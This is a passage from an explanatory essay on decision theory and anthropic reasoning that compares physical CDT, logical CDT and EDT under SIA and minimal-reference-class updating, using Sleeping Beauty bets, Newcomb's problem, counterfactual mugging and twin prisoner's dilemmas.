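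A third ratifiable policy is to press with probability 0.1127. It loses the group an average of 16 cents, more than any other policy. It is ratifiable under physical CDT because the slope of ex ante utility is zero at the bottom of the curve as well as at the top. Updating with SIA can't prevent this, because there are always three copies and all have the same evidence.

The result is worse if the copies are deterministic. Three identical programs all press or all refrain, so the best they can do is press and win $2. Let q be an agent's probability that the other two press. Under physical CDT, pressing is worth

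2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1,

and not pressing is worth 3q. The agent refrains whatever q is, and so do its copies, and they get nothing. If the prize were $1,000, pressing would still look worse by exactly $1, and the copies would give up $997. In the $5 game, an agent that was unsure of the others would press only if it saw more than a 20% chance that one of them would press and the other would not. Identical programs in identical rooms never differ in this way.

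This is the psychological twins' dilemma, except that these copies don't have conflicting interests. The theorem doesn't apply because it requires the instances to randomize independently, which deterministic copies cannot do.

A logical CDT agent sets the output that all three copies share. Setting it to "press" is worth $2 and "don't press" is worth $0, so the agent presses. If its procedure can return a probability, it compares the values of W and chooses 0.8873. An EDT agent that is sure its copies will act as it does reaches the same answers by conditioning.

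### What the evidential result requires

The corresponding theorem for EDT is that an agent that uses minimal-reference-class updating and has only one possible observation chooses the ex ante optimal policy. No other policy looks best to that agent unless there is a tie.

The argument is short. Let E be the set of worlds that this kind of updating leaves open, which are those where somebody has the agent's evidence. An EDT agent values a policy a for this observation at

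Σ P(w | a) · U(w) / P(E | a),

where the sum runs over the worlds w in E. Suppose that P(E | a), the probability that somebody has this evidence, is the same for every policy. The agent is then dividing every policy's value by the same number. What happens outside E also does not depend on a, since nobody there sees the evidence. The agent therefore ranks the policies just as it would have ranked them beforehand. The driver, for instance, reaches an exit on every trip, so he rules nothing out and values each policy at 4c − 3c².

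*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* identifies two assumptions behind this theorem. The agent must expect others to choose as it does if and only if they have exactly the same evidence, and it must care about their payoffs as much as its own. Conitzer's Beauties in the white and black rooms violate the first, because they make the same choices despite having different evidence, so they lose money even without SIA. The selfish bettor with the calculator violates the second.

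The argument also needs P(E | a) to be constant. This holds in the problems Piccione and Rubinstein study, where an agent's response to an observation can't affect anything until somebody has made the observation. It can fail when there are predictors. In Parfit's hitchhiker, how likely you are to find yourself in town depends on whether you would pay once there. If the driver reads your face instead of running a copy of you, nobody has the evidence "I am in town" in the worlds where she leaves you behind. Updating rules out those worlds, so an EDT agent that updates refuses to pay.

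An agent with several possible observations can also get less than it could. Suppose an agent sees a red light and later a green one, with no memory of the red. It gets $2 for choosing B both times, $1 for choosing A both times, and nothing for choosing one of each. If it expects to choose A at the green light and thinks its choice at the red light is no evidence about its choice at the green, then A is its best choice at the red light. The same reasoning applies at the green light, so the agent can end up with only $1. An updateless agent avoids this by comparing plans that cover both lights.

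The theorem also covers logical CDT, and in one respect it fits logical CDT better than EDT. The proof assumes that the agent's choice on one observation does not change its choices on other observations. An EDT agent may well reject this assumption, since all of its choices reflect the same character. A logical CDT agent meets it automatically if the agent treats the observations as separate inputs and cuts the arrows into the node it sets. For the same reason, this agent too can get stuck on A at the two lights.

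### The four combinations

These agents differ in whether they credit their choice with the effects of one instance or of all instances, and in whether they use SIA. In the table below, the first amount in each cell is the most that Beauty would agree to lose on heads to win $1 on tails each time she wakes. The second is the most that an agent with very many copies would risk to win $1 by betting on the calculator's answer. The ex ante limits are $2 and $99.

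| | With SIA | Without SIA (minimal-reference-class updating) |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit for one instance:** physical CDT | Correct: $2 and $99 | Undercounts: $1 and $1 |
| **Credit for all instances:** EDT and logical CDT | Double counts: $4 and $9,801 | Correct: $2 and $99 |

SIA multiplies the weight of each world w by N(w), the number of instances with the agent's evidence. Crediting a choice with the effects of all those instances also multiplies by N(w). An agent needs exactly one of these two factors.

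Logical CDT's place in the bottom row depends on how it treats evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula belongs on the right as written, but adding SIA moves it to the left.

An agent in the top right cell, a halfer who follows physical CDT, has neither factor and loses money by accepting Hitchcock's bets. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* presents a similar loss as a dilemma between clones. Each clone does better by opening a box whatever the other does, but if both do, each has an expected loss of $10. A clone who follows EDT leaves the box shut.

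In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) treat the two correct cells as two natural kinds of equilibrium for a forgetful player. The two are not equally good. In the button game, agents in both cells accept pressing with probability 0.8873, but an agent in the top left cell also accepts the worst available policy.

The table shows which belief would lead to good bets under an agent's decision theory, but this does not make the belief true. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, argues against halving without mentioning bets. He imagines that Beauty dreams before the experimenters wake her, with a credence in heads of 1/2. When she learns that they have woken her today, principles that many halfers accept require her credence to fall below 1/2. If thirders are right for reasons like this one, an EDT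 agent would need a false belief to bet well. Schwarz suggests that in one variant of the problem, the right credence might itself depend on whether we judge updating rules by EDT or by CDT.

### Treating predictions as copies

A defender of physical CDT could try to get the benefits of the bottom row by changing its beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the predictor works by running a perfect simulation of the agent. An agent looking at the two boxes can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation, and might give each a probability of 1/2. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the closed box. If it is real, taking one box costs $1,000. One box is therefore better by

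0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

and a physical CDT agent takes it. This assumes that the simulation cares about the money the real agent will get.

The same reasoning leads a physical CDT agent to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker if the driver decides whether to give the agent a ride by running a perfect simulation of the agent in town. An agent that expects to pay thinks it is equally likely to be in the simulation or in the real town. Paying gains $999,000 in the simulation and costs $1,000 in the real town. The simulation also makes the evidential theorem hold again, because the simulated agent has the evidence "I am in town" even when the driver leaves the real agent behind.

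The simulation approach differs from logical CDT, although both recommend taking one box. Under logical CDT, the agent's choice affects both its act and the prediction, so taking one box is better by $999,000. Under the simulation approach, the choice affects only one of them, and the agent does not know which. Taking one box is then better by half as much, $499,500, because the agent divides its credence evenly between being each of the two instances.

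The choice of anthropic rule matters when the predictor is fallible. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin. On heads, she fills the box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. As in Sleeping Beauty, there is one instance of the agent on heads and two on tails. An agent who uses SIA assigns a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, while a halfer assigns 1/4.

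With $1,000,000 at stake, both take one box. Suppose the prize is only M dollars. The policy of taking one box raises the chance of the prize by half and costs $1,000, so it is ex ante optimal when M is above 2,000. All four cells of the table give a limit:

- Physical CDT with SIA compares M/3 with 2/3 × $1,000 and takes one box when M is above 2,000.
- Physical CDT without SIA compares M/4 with 3/4 × $1,000 and holds out for a prize above $3,000.
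- Logical CDT without SIA compares M/2 with $1,000 and takes one box when M is above 2,000.
- Logical CDT with SIA thinks tails has a probability of 2/3, compares 2M/3 with $1,000, and takes one box for any prize above $1,500.

An updateful logical CDT agent can therefore double count in Newcomb's problem itself, if it thinks that it might be a simulation.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far physical CDT can go by treating every predictor and every similar agent as a set of simulations. In their main example, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, Theodora. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora takes a drug that erases her memory and makes her choice twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is more indecisive. If Dorothea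 cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

A group of three copies of Dorothea would behave like this, though no single copy would. Suppose that at each awakening Theodora simulates Dorothea three times, then with probability 5/6 does what the majority does, and otherwise does the opposite. This gives exactly F(p). There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under SIA her probability of being the real one is only 1/7.

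With those beliefs, physical CDT endorses three policies. The first is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, which is ex ante optimal and worth about 2.19. The second is never to cooperate, which is worth about 2.08. The third is to cooperate with probability about 0.36, which is the worst policy available and worth about 1.68.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the method works whenever a finite number of simulated choices can reproduce the dependence, as they do here. This requires F to be a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts that can be written without negative coefficients. If F is only continuous, the agent can approximate it with more and more simulations, and the optimal policies of the approximate problems approach those of the original problem.

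If F is also differentiable, the agent doesn't need to imagine simulations. Cooper and colleagues define a rule called *Generalised Generalised Thirding*, which weights each thing in the world that depends on the agent by how readily its behavior changes when the agent's policy changes slightly. The agent's credence that it is that thing is proportional to the weight times the expected number of times the thing acts. Under this rule, a policy is ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards another act would raise ex ante utility at a positive rate, so every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable. The proof extends Piccione and Rubinstein's, with the weights replacing the number of copies.

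The method can fail if a small change in the agent's policy makes a predictor's behavior change abruptly. Cooper and colleagues prove that for at least one such problem, no reasonable beliefs would lead physical CDT to endorse the best policy. They count beliefs as reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

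Suppose two predictors each simulate the agent and vote to fill the closed box only if the agent is certain to take one box. A single vote is enough to fill it. Being certain to take one box is worth $1,000,000, and any other policy is worth at most $1,000. If a physical CDT agent plans to take one box but is in one of the simulations, its choice makes no difference, because the other predictor will vote to fill the box anyway. If it is the real agent, it gains $1,000 by taking both. It therefore takes both boxes, however it divides its credence between being simulated and being real. A logical CDT agent's choice changes both votes, so it takes only one box.

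Cooper and colleagues also show that they need the assumption that different choices are randomized independently. If the three copies in the button game used the same coin, they would always press together, and the best policy would be to press every time. But each copy would then think it could save the group a dollar by refraining.

The method requires an agent to give some credence to being something that does not share its observations. If twins wear shoes of different colors, each can see that she is not the other, but a physical CDT agent who acts on this knowledge defects. To cooperate, she has to reason as if she might be her sister. If a predictor only reads notes about the agent, the prediction has no experiences at all, yet the agent must reason as if it might be that prediction.

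The credences are also not unique. A predictor who runs one simulation could run two and ignore one, which would change the agent's probability of being real without changing what it should do. In general, infinitely many sets of weights lead to the same ratifiable policies. This doesn't matter if the weights are only used to calculate a policy's effects, but it is a problem for anyone who treats them as the answer to "Where am I?" That question should have one answer, and nothing in the problem determines which set of weights gives it.

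## What would stop the double counting, and at what cost?

An agent that treats its choice as the choice of all its copies must not also count those copies when it forms its beliefs. The simplest way to ensure this is for the agent never to update its beliefs on evidence.

### Betting without updating

Christiano, who devised the calculator bet, concludes from it that Bayesian updating describes what an expected-utility calculation does, so an agent that updates before calculating counts the evidence twice. His EDT agent evaluates each policy with its prior probabilities, and evidence matters only through the number of copies that have it. In the calculator bet, the agent will risk up to $99 to win $1, which is the ex ante limit. Someone 99% confident in X would accept the same odds, but the agent's calculation keeps X at 50% throughout.

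He argues that the usual reasons for updating are really reasons for betting in a certain way. Dutch book arguments show which odds an agent should offer, and counting the observers who share its evidence shows how often observers in its position will be right. Neither determines which probabilities an agent should put into its formula if it cares about everybody's winnings. If an agent's beliefs are just the odds at which it would bet, they are a result of the calculation.

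The method also works for logical CDT. In everyday cases, an agent of either kind behaves much as if it had updated. For example, it carries an umbrella when it sees dark clouds because that policy was the best one by its prior. Rain is likely in the worlds where dark clouds appear, and the policy changes nothing in the worlds where they don't.

The results are stranger when your action in one situation affects somebody in another. Christiano imagines that you are split into two copies, A and B, each with a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. Before you know which copy you are, pressing is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 to you, even if you are selfish. Then you learn that you are A. A selfish agent that updates on this refuses to press, while an updateless one presses and gives up $1 for B's benefit. Christiano regards this as a question about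 values or identity, and points out that both copies would have gained from a prior agreement to care about each other. But someone who adopted updatelessness to correct how they bet may not have expected it to affect whom they should care about.

Wei Dai, who helped develop *updateless decision theory* (UDT), counts this among its unsolved problems. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he says that UDT avoids it by assuming that agents have no values centered on themselves, although people seem to have such values. UDT also treats the choice between anthropic rules as a choice between preferences, and he asks where those preferences are supposed to come from.

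### L-zombies

*Operationalizing FDT* adopts a patch for both EDT and FDT. Under this patch, the agent never revises its beliefs about the physical world or mathematics because of an observation, but it may revise its mathematical beliefs to some extent in response to logical arguments. The post describes the approach to observations as a variant of minimal-reference-class updating called "L-zombie anthropics".

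An *L-zombie* (short for "logical zombie") is a person who could have existed but doesn't, because nobody runs the program that would compute their thoughts, including the thought "I exist". Minimal-reference-class updating rules out the worlds in which nobody has your evidence. The L-zombie variant keeps those worlds, because the program that would respond to your evidence is a mathematical object whether or not anybody runs it, and other people's actions may depend on what it would return. In Parfit's hitchhiker, you never reach town in the worlds where the driver leaves you behind, but she leaves you behind because of what you would do in town. An agent that keeps those worlds in its calculation pays her.

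The difference also matters in Conitzer's case of the white room and the black room. When White follows EDT with minimal-reference-class updating, she rules out the world that has only a black room, values the waking bet at +4 and walks into a sure loss. If she keeps all three worlds, and still assumes that Black chooses as she does, accepting is worth

1/2 × 18 − 1/4 × 24 − 1/4 × 24 = −3,

so she refuses.

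The drawback is that her beliefs about the physical world never move from her prior. Taken literally, the approach doesn't even let her conclude from her experiences that she exists. If the universe is small, far more people are possible than actual, so she should think she is probably an L-zombie, someone who is possible but not actual. *Operationalizing FDT* describes the fix as philosophically suspicious. A commenter saw no difficulty, arguing that probabilities are only a rough abstraction and the agent can simply not update. That answer is reasonable for someone who only wants to place good bets, but it is less help to an astronomer who wants to know how old the universe is.

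### Arithmetic in the head and on a calculator

Because the patch has one rule for observations and another for logical arguments, the agent has to tell the two apart, which is awkward in the quadratic residue example. To find out whether 139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159, you can raise it to the power 157079 and divide the result by 314159. The remainder is 1 if 139926 is a quadratic residue and 314158 if it isn't. With repeated squaring, this takes 26 multiplications.

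If each copy does the 26 multiplications in its head, with an independent 1% chance of a mistake, the answer "true" is the result of a logical argument. An agent that fully updates on it double counts and risks up to $9,801 to win $1. If a calculator does the multiplications with the same error rate, reading the display is an observation, so the agent risks at most $99, even though the evidence is equally good. It is also unclear what the agent should do if it does the first 13 multiplications in its head and the rest on the calculator, or if a surgeon implants the calculator in its brain. *Operationalizing FDT* calls the boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and leaves open whether a better method exists.

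Readers argued about the same boundary in the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. One thought it natural to update on computations but not on observations, since such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The post's author replied that there is no sharp distinction between the two, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that we can cleanly separate truths of logic and meaning from truths about the world. The reader answered that we can define one by giving the agent a prior over universes and a channel for its observations, then letting it update on whatever it calculates internally but not on anything that arrives through the channel.

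This definition makes the boundary precise but no less arbitrary. An engineer could put the calculator chip on either side of the channel, and moving it would change the agent's limit from $99 to $9,801. The agent would bet correctly wherever the chip was if it also treated its own fallible arithmetic as an observation. But almost all reasoning is fallible, so the agent would then have very little left to update on.

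### A prior over mathematics

An agent can instead accept that consequence and extend updatelessness to all of mathematics. It keeps a fixed prior over mathematical statements, and chooses the policy that is best by that prior, whatever it later calculates or proves. Mental arithmetic and the calculator then give the same limit of $99. The extension also protects the agent from Finnveden's Dutch book, in which half the copies try to prove Y and half try to prove Z. By the prior, a policy of accepting the bet offered after a successful proof is worth

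0.25 × N × 0.70 − 0.5 × N/2 × 1.20 = −0.125N dollars,

so an EDT agent refuses it even if it counts every successful prover. So does a logical CDT agent whose procedure has a single output for all of them.

The drawback is clearest in *counterfactual mugging*. In the original version, a trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts you would have paid on tails. She tells you it landed tails. The logical version in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The digit is 8, which is even, so she asks you for $100. Had it been odd, she would have given you $10,000 if she predicted you would pay when it was even.

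An updateful agent refuses, whether it follows EDT or logical CDT, even if it forgets what is downstream of its procedure. An agent that uses its prior for the digit compares policies instead, and the value of paying depends on how likely it thought an odd digit was:

| Prior probability that the digit is odd | Value of the policy of paying |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 |
| 10% | $910 |
| 1/101 (about 1%) | $0 |
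| 0.1% | −$89.90 |
| 0% | −$100 |

Paying looks sensible if you haven't worked out the digit (the top row) and absurd if you know it is 8 (the bottom row). *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* contrasts a "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit, and should pay, with a "smart" agent to which the digit is as obvious as 1 = 1, and which should refuse. But if the stupid agent had to write the smart one, it would write one that pays. As *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explains, the stupid agent decides only whether its creation should pay, which amounts to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An agent that bets on digits of pi at all should take that bet. The agent it writes must then keep paying for the sake of a world that it can prove is impossible.

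A payer can defend paying without mentioning impossible worlds. Suppose the predictor picks the position of the digit at random and plays the game 1,000 times. About half of the digits will be odd, so someone who always pays will actually receive $10,000 about 500 times and hand over $100 about 500 times. This defense assumes that the predictor doesn't choose digits for being even. If she looks the digits up first and only plays with even ones, the payer loses $100 every time.

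*Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* offers a different argument to people who care only about the world they are in. Its predictor asks for $100 whichever way a coin lands, and pays $10,000 if she predicts that you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 on heads and on tails, and someone who never pays gets nothing. The post's conclusion is that considering only your own branch is a mistake. This is true for an agent that sees no connection between its two choices, such as a logical CDT agent with a separate output for each result of the toss. But an updateful EDT agent may well pay here. If it thinks that paying now raises the probability that it would have paid in the other case by even two percentage points, then paying $100 raises its expected winnings by $200. It has no such reason to pay in the original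 mugging, because nobody who pays there receives anything.

In the logical version, the predictor must also know what you would do if a false mathematical statement were true. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* proposes that she replace every calculation of the digit's parity in your program with the opposite answer, then run the program. A commenter replied that there is no objective answer to what you would do if the digit had the other parity, so her result depends on how she chose to edit you. There is a definite answer to what you would do if somebody *told* you it had the other parity, since she can feed your program that sentence, but the answer is less clear if you check the digit yourself. A discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that she compare proofs, and predict that you pay when "if the digit is even, the agent pays" has a shorter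 proof than "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". This method would misjudge an agent whenever the digit was very easy to calculate, because a short proof that the digit is odd also gives a short proof of any statement that begins "if the digit is even".

### How ignorant should the prior be?

Even if the predictor's question is clear, the agent needs a prior that does not already favor the correct answer. Some good methods of predicting sequences don't provide one. A *universal inductor*, a relative of the logical inductor, favors sequences that short programs can print. A short program can print the digits of pi, but a sequence that matches pi for thousands of digits and then departs from it usually needs a longer one. *A failed attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors* points out that a powerful universal inductor therefore favors the correct digits before it has learned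 any arithmetic. Its prior for an odd digit could easily be below 1/101, the point at which paying stops being worthwhile. In that case, an agent that used this prior would refuse to pay.

A prior can also contain too little information. It must leave the digit uncertain but imply that a calculation would reveal it. Otherwise, the agent will see no reason to do the calculation before an ordinary bet on the digit. The prior must also reflect how the predictor works, or the agent will see no reason to pay. And if it assigns non-negligible probability to 2 + 2 = 5, the agent will give up money to benefit copies of itself in worlds where that is true.

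*The Many Counterfactuals of Counterfactual Mugging* adds that you need a prior for why the predictor asked about this fact and not another. If she uses the first digits of huge powers, about 61% are odd, because low digits are more common under Benford's law. If she uses digits of pi, 50% are odd. When the prize is $10,000, paying is worthwhile either way. But if the prize is $80 and she still asks for $100, paying is worth 0.61 × $80 − 0.39 × $100 = $9.80 with powers and 0.5 × $80 − 0.5 × $100 = −$10 with pi.

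An updateful agent can correct a poor prior as it learns more, but an agent that is updateless about everything can't. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* says that no rule determines, for every agent regardless of its beliefs, when new information should affect its acts. Each agent has to decide this by its own prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that work badly together. The reader who wanted to update on computations accepted the loss in logical counterfactual mugging to avoid these problems, since such muggings are presumably rare. The post's author thought similar situations might arise when agents bargain.

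### Returning to physical CDT

Physical CDT with SIA gets the calculator bet and Beauty's bets right, and it lets an agent learn from both observations and proofs. But it loses the cooperation that made EDT and logical CDT attractive. The agent defects against its twin and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, unless it thinks it might be a simulation.

*Operationalizing FDT* gives a variant of the button game in which this seems especially hard to accept. The three identical, deterministic copies get $1,000 if at least two of them press and lose $1 if exactly one does, and pressing is otherwise free. A physical CDT agent reasons that its choice makes no difference if the other two press, and that pressing loses $1 if neither does, so it refrains unless it is certain that the others will press. All three copies refrain, and the agent misses out on $1,000 to avoid a penalty it could never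 have paid, since identical programs cannot produce exactly one press. The post's author admits that FDT also considers logically impossible cases, but finds its use of them more reasonable than physical CDT's.

A defender can reply that a physical CDT agent would choose to commit in advance to pressing, or to cooperating with future twins. This helps only if the agent can commit before the situation arises. It doesn't help with similar agents who have always been beyond its causal influence, because no earlier commitment could have affected them.

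### Denying that there is a mistake

The remaining option is to keep both EDT and SIA and accept the bets, which Anthony DiGiovanni defends in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He thinks that when Beauty wakes, she should consider both how likely tails is and how many bets her choice determines if the coin landed tails. There is nothing strange about letting both affect the odds she accepts. If a bookmaker promised to double an ordinary bettor's winnings on tails, the bettor would also accept odds that did not match her confidence in tails.

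This leaves Briggs's Dutch book, in which the same combination loses Beauty $4.10 however the coin lands. DiGiovanni argues that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, EDT itself tells her to rule out the waking bet, because she has not yet updated on anything. If she can't commit, then on waking she believes that tails is more likely, and refusing the bet would mean acting on probabilities she no longer holds. The loss is certain only from Sunday's perspective, a perspective she no longer has, and an agent who never had it has even less reason to care about the loss. He compares this to a person who should commit to paying in counterfactual mugging if she has the chance, but need not pay if she is "born into" the problem.

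One objection is that this makes Beauty dynamically inconsistent. If she would commit on Sunday to acting as if she had not updated, it is hard to see in what sense she accepts her rule for updating. DiGiovanni answers that EDT tells an agent to choose the best of its available acts. A commitment removes some of those acts, so an agent with the same beliefs can act differently depending on whether it has committed. He has no argument against someone who holds as a basic principle that choices must be ex ante optimal, but he notes that the Dutch book was supposed to persuade people who do not already accept that principle.

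A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* further weakens the charge of inconsistency. In the philosophical literature, an agent is dynamically inconsistent if it makes a plan and later fails to follow it. A *sophisticated* chooser, which predicts its later choices and plans around them, is never inconsistent in this sense, even though it refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Beauty is also consistent if she takes Sunday's bet because she foresees taking the waking bet. But she lacks a decision theory that she would choose to keep, since on Sunday she would prefer to become an agent that refuses the waking bet. The dispute is over whether rationality requires such a theory, so the demand for consistency can't settle it.

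DiGiovanni's defense is weaker for the lottery in which the agent makes 1,000 copies of itself if its ticket wins. The copies all share the state of mind in which the agent chooses its policy. If it gets a chance to commit at that moment, it already thinks it has probably won, so it commits to buying the ticket. Only an earlier commitment would have prevented this. DiGiovanni can say that the agent's belief is correct given SIA, but then he must also accept that an agent can make itself confident of winning any lottery by planning to copy itself.

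He also argues that the world in which the coin landed the other way does not exist, but this doesn't help when there are many bets. With 1,000 copies and 100 statements, half of them true, a group that always accepts the calculator bet loses $450,500 in the actual world. An EDT agent can avoid this loss if it thinks that its choice also settles what the copies do about the other statements. Accepting then costs the group $450,500 whether or not the agent's own statement is true, so updating makes no difference and the agent refuses. A logical CDT agent that treats each statement as a separate input can't avoid the loss this way, because it sets one output at a time. It values each bet at about $880 for the group and loses the whole amount. Denying the mistake is therefore more costly for this version of logical CDT than for EDT.

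### Should beliefs depend on betting?

DiGiovanni adds that the patched theory can also be exploited, since Conitzer's two Beauties lose money even under minimal-reference-class updating. This is a good argument against recommending that rule on the grounds that it prevents Dutch books. The argument does not apply to the L-zombie form, under which White refuses the bet, or to fully updateless agents.

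His last argument is that beliefs should not depend on decision theory or altruism. Suppose Beauty is undecided between EDT and physical CDT. If she picks her anthropic rule by its betting results, she should think that tails has a probability of 1/2 if EDT is right and 2/3 if CDT is right. But the coin landed before she woke, and neither her views on rational choice nor her becoming less selfish is evidence about how it landed. DiGiovanni also asks whether someone who made only one decision in their life, and could not be Dutch-booked, would have no reason to prefer one belief to another.

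DiGiovanni thinks that the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) has support that doesn't involve bets. Suppose a world w contains M observers, and N(w) of them see what you see. If you exist in w and are equally likely to be any of its observers, the probability that you see this is N(w)/M. If your chance of existing was also proportional to M, you multiply by M and get N(w), the weight that SIA uses. If you were certain to exist, you keep N(w)/M, which gives a rival rule called the Self-Sampling Assumption. DiGiovanni admits that "How likely was I to exist?" is a strange question, and he has some sympathy for minimal-reference-class updating.

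Christiano can accept much of this. An updateless agent doesn't have to choose between 1/2 and 2/3 to place its bets, because it never uses an anthropic rule to make decisions. It can leave the question of what to believe about the coin to someone who isn't betting. DiGiovanni finds this division arbitrary, because Christiano judges priors by standards such as simplicity but doesn't apply similar standards to rules for updating.

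## Do these theories cooperate with agents that are similar but not identical?

In the examples so far, every copy runs the same procedure as the agent. EDT and logical CDT then mostly agree, because the agent's choice is conclusive evidence about the copies' choices and also determines them. Two people who merely think alike are a harder case, because EDT can treat one person's choice as partial evidence about the other's, while logical CDT has to either draw an arrow from a procedure's output node to the other person's act or leave it out.

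### Two approximations of one procedure

The post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that logical CDT loses much of the cooperation that its defenders claim for it because of this difference. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on an ideal decision procedure, but neither has time to run it in full. Alice estimates expected utilities from a random sample of possible outcomes, and Bob uses rules of thumb. They can't communicate, and each can pay $1 to send the other $10.

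Let I be what the ideal procedure returns in this game, A what Alice's approximation returns, and B what Bob's returns. The graph has two branches:

- I → A → Alice's act
- I → B → Bob's act

The arrows start at I because the post treats an approximation as the ideal procedure plus some noise. The post describes this as natural but admits that it has no great argument for it. Suppose the noise in A is independent of the noise in B, each approximation matches I 90% of the time, and Alice thinks I is equally likely to be "pay" or "don't pay".

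If Alice follows EDT, she conditions on A. Given that A is "pay", I is "pay" with probability 0.9, so Bob pays with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Given that A is "don't pay", he pays with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The difference, d = 0.64, is her *acausal influence* on Bob. Paying costs her $1 and raises the amount she expects to get from him by $10d, so she pays whenever d is above 0.1.

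If Alice follows logical CDT, she sets A to "pay" and cuts the arrow from I to A. Only her own act is downstream of A, so B does not change.

| | EDT | Logical CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Bob pays if Alice pays | 82% | 50% |
| Probability that Bob pays if Alice doesn't | 18% | 50% |
| Value of paying | $7.20 | $4.00 |
| Value of not paying | $1.80 | $5.00 |

So she keeps her dollar. If Bob follows logical CDT too, both end up with nothing, though each could have had $9.

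EDT recommends paying even if the approximations are fairly rough. If each matches I with probability r, then d = (2r − 1)², which is above 0.1 when r is above about 66%. Under logical CDT, Alice refuses even if r is 99.9%.

If she assigns probability s to Bob running exactly the same approximation as she is, paying is worthwhile when 10s is above 1. The post argues that s will be far too small, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a decision theory and the slightest difference between two of them breaks the logical link. It also criticizes Levinstein and Soares for saying that a twin who runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm will cooperate, without explaining why an approximation is enough. The post compares this to a physical CDT agent who regards a perfect physical duplicate as herself. She would cooperate with the duplicate, but would stop if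 one of their rooms were painted a different color.

The post suggests that logical CDT might even take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor relies on general knowledge of psychology. If the predictor instead builds a rough model of this particular agent, her prediction is downstream of the agent's output, and logical CDT takes only one box.

The argument applies only to versions of logical CDT that remove the arrows pointing into the output node. If those arrows stay in place, Alice pays for the same reason an EDT agent does.

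EDT doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Alice and Bob might be so bad at approximating the ideal procedure that they misjudge the correlation between them. The post also considers agents who start from a few simple principles and improve them over time, instead of approximating an ideal. Small differences at the start could then leave them with little correlation. And if Alice learned the value of I, Bob's choice would depend only on his own noise, so her choice would give her no evidence about his.

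### Which node should the agent set?

A defender of logical CDT can reply that Alice is intervening in the wrong place and should set I, the abstract procedure that she and Bob share. One reader of the post gave this reply, arguing that logical nodes are practical devices for modeling a decision's results, and that their details don't follow from the history of one's software.

Setting I does make Alice pay. If I is "pay", Bob pays 90% of the time, and if it is "don't pay", he pays 10% of the time. Paying is worth 0.9 × $10 − $1 = $8, and not paying is worth $1. But this calculation assumes that her choice determines what the ideal procedure returns, when her approximation gets the ideal answer only 90% of the time. The error matters more when the approximations are poor. With r at 60%, d is only 0.04, so an EDT agent values paying at $0.60 less than not paying, while an agent that sets I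 values it at 0.2 × $10 − $1 = $1 more.

The post examines a similar proposal, in which each player imagines being the ideal agent. Suppose Alice does this and knows that Bob does too. Bob imagines an ideal agent playing against another ideal agent, so he will pay. But the ideal agent in Alice's game faces someone who only imagines being ideal, so the procedure receives a different input. Bob's act depends on what the procedure returns for his input, not on what it returns for Alice's. She therefore expects him to pay, and keeps her dollar. Bob reasons the same way about her, so neither pays.

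Another reply is that the ideal procedure is hard to run only in complicated situations, so perhaps both players run it exactly in simple games and approximate it elsewhere. They would then share a node for simple games, and setting it would affect both players' choices. The post objects that the players would have to agree exactly on which games are simple, since it treats the node as a table of everything the procedure returns for those games. This seems too strict, because FDT sets the output for one input at a time, and a disagreement about some other game needn't affect this one. The more serious objection is that real situations are rarely simple enough for anyone to run the ideal procedure exactly.

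The players might also settle on the same approximation because it is a *Schelling point*, an option that stands out enough for people to choose it without communicating. This would help EDT by raising the correlation between their choices, but it would help logical CDT only if the Schelling point were precise enough to specify one function. A player with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to use the same approximation as a weaker player.

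The conditional independence test for logical graphs supports including I, since A and B are correlated but become independent given I. However, the test doesn't settle the right level of abstraction, because it doesn't determine which node counts as Alice's choice. If she may set any node that influences her act, she could set the gene in the smoking case, and she would then give up smoking to avoid having the gene. To rule this out, a defender has to explain why the ideal procedure is part of her choice but the gene isn't.

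The two cases have the same graph. The gene has arrows to smoking and cancer, just as node I has arrows to A and B. The cut that lets a logical CDT agent smoke also makes her refuse to pay Bob. An EDT agent who accepts Eells's defense can both smoke and pay Bob. She can feel the desire that the gene produces, but she can't feel what the ideal procedure would return, because she is still trying to work that out.

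According to the post, someone who wants a theory to cooperate with similar opponents has a reason to prefer conditioning to intervening. The post doesn't claim that defecting against a similar player is a mistake by any neutral standard. EDT and logical CDT each maximize expected utility as they define it.

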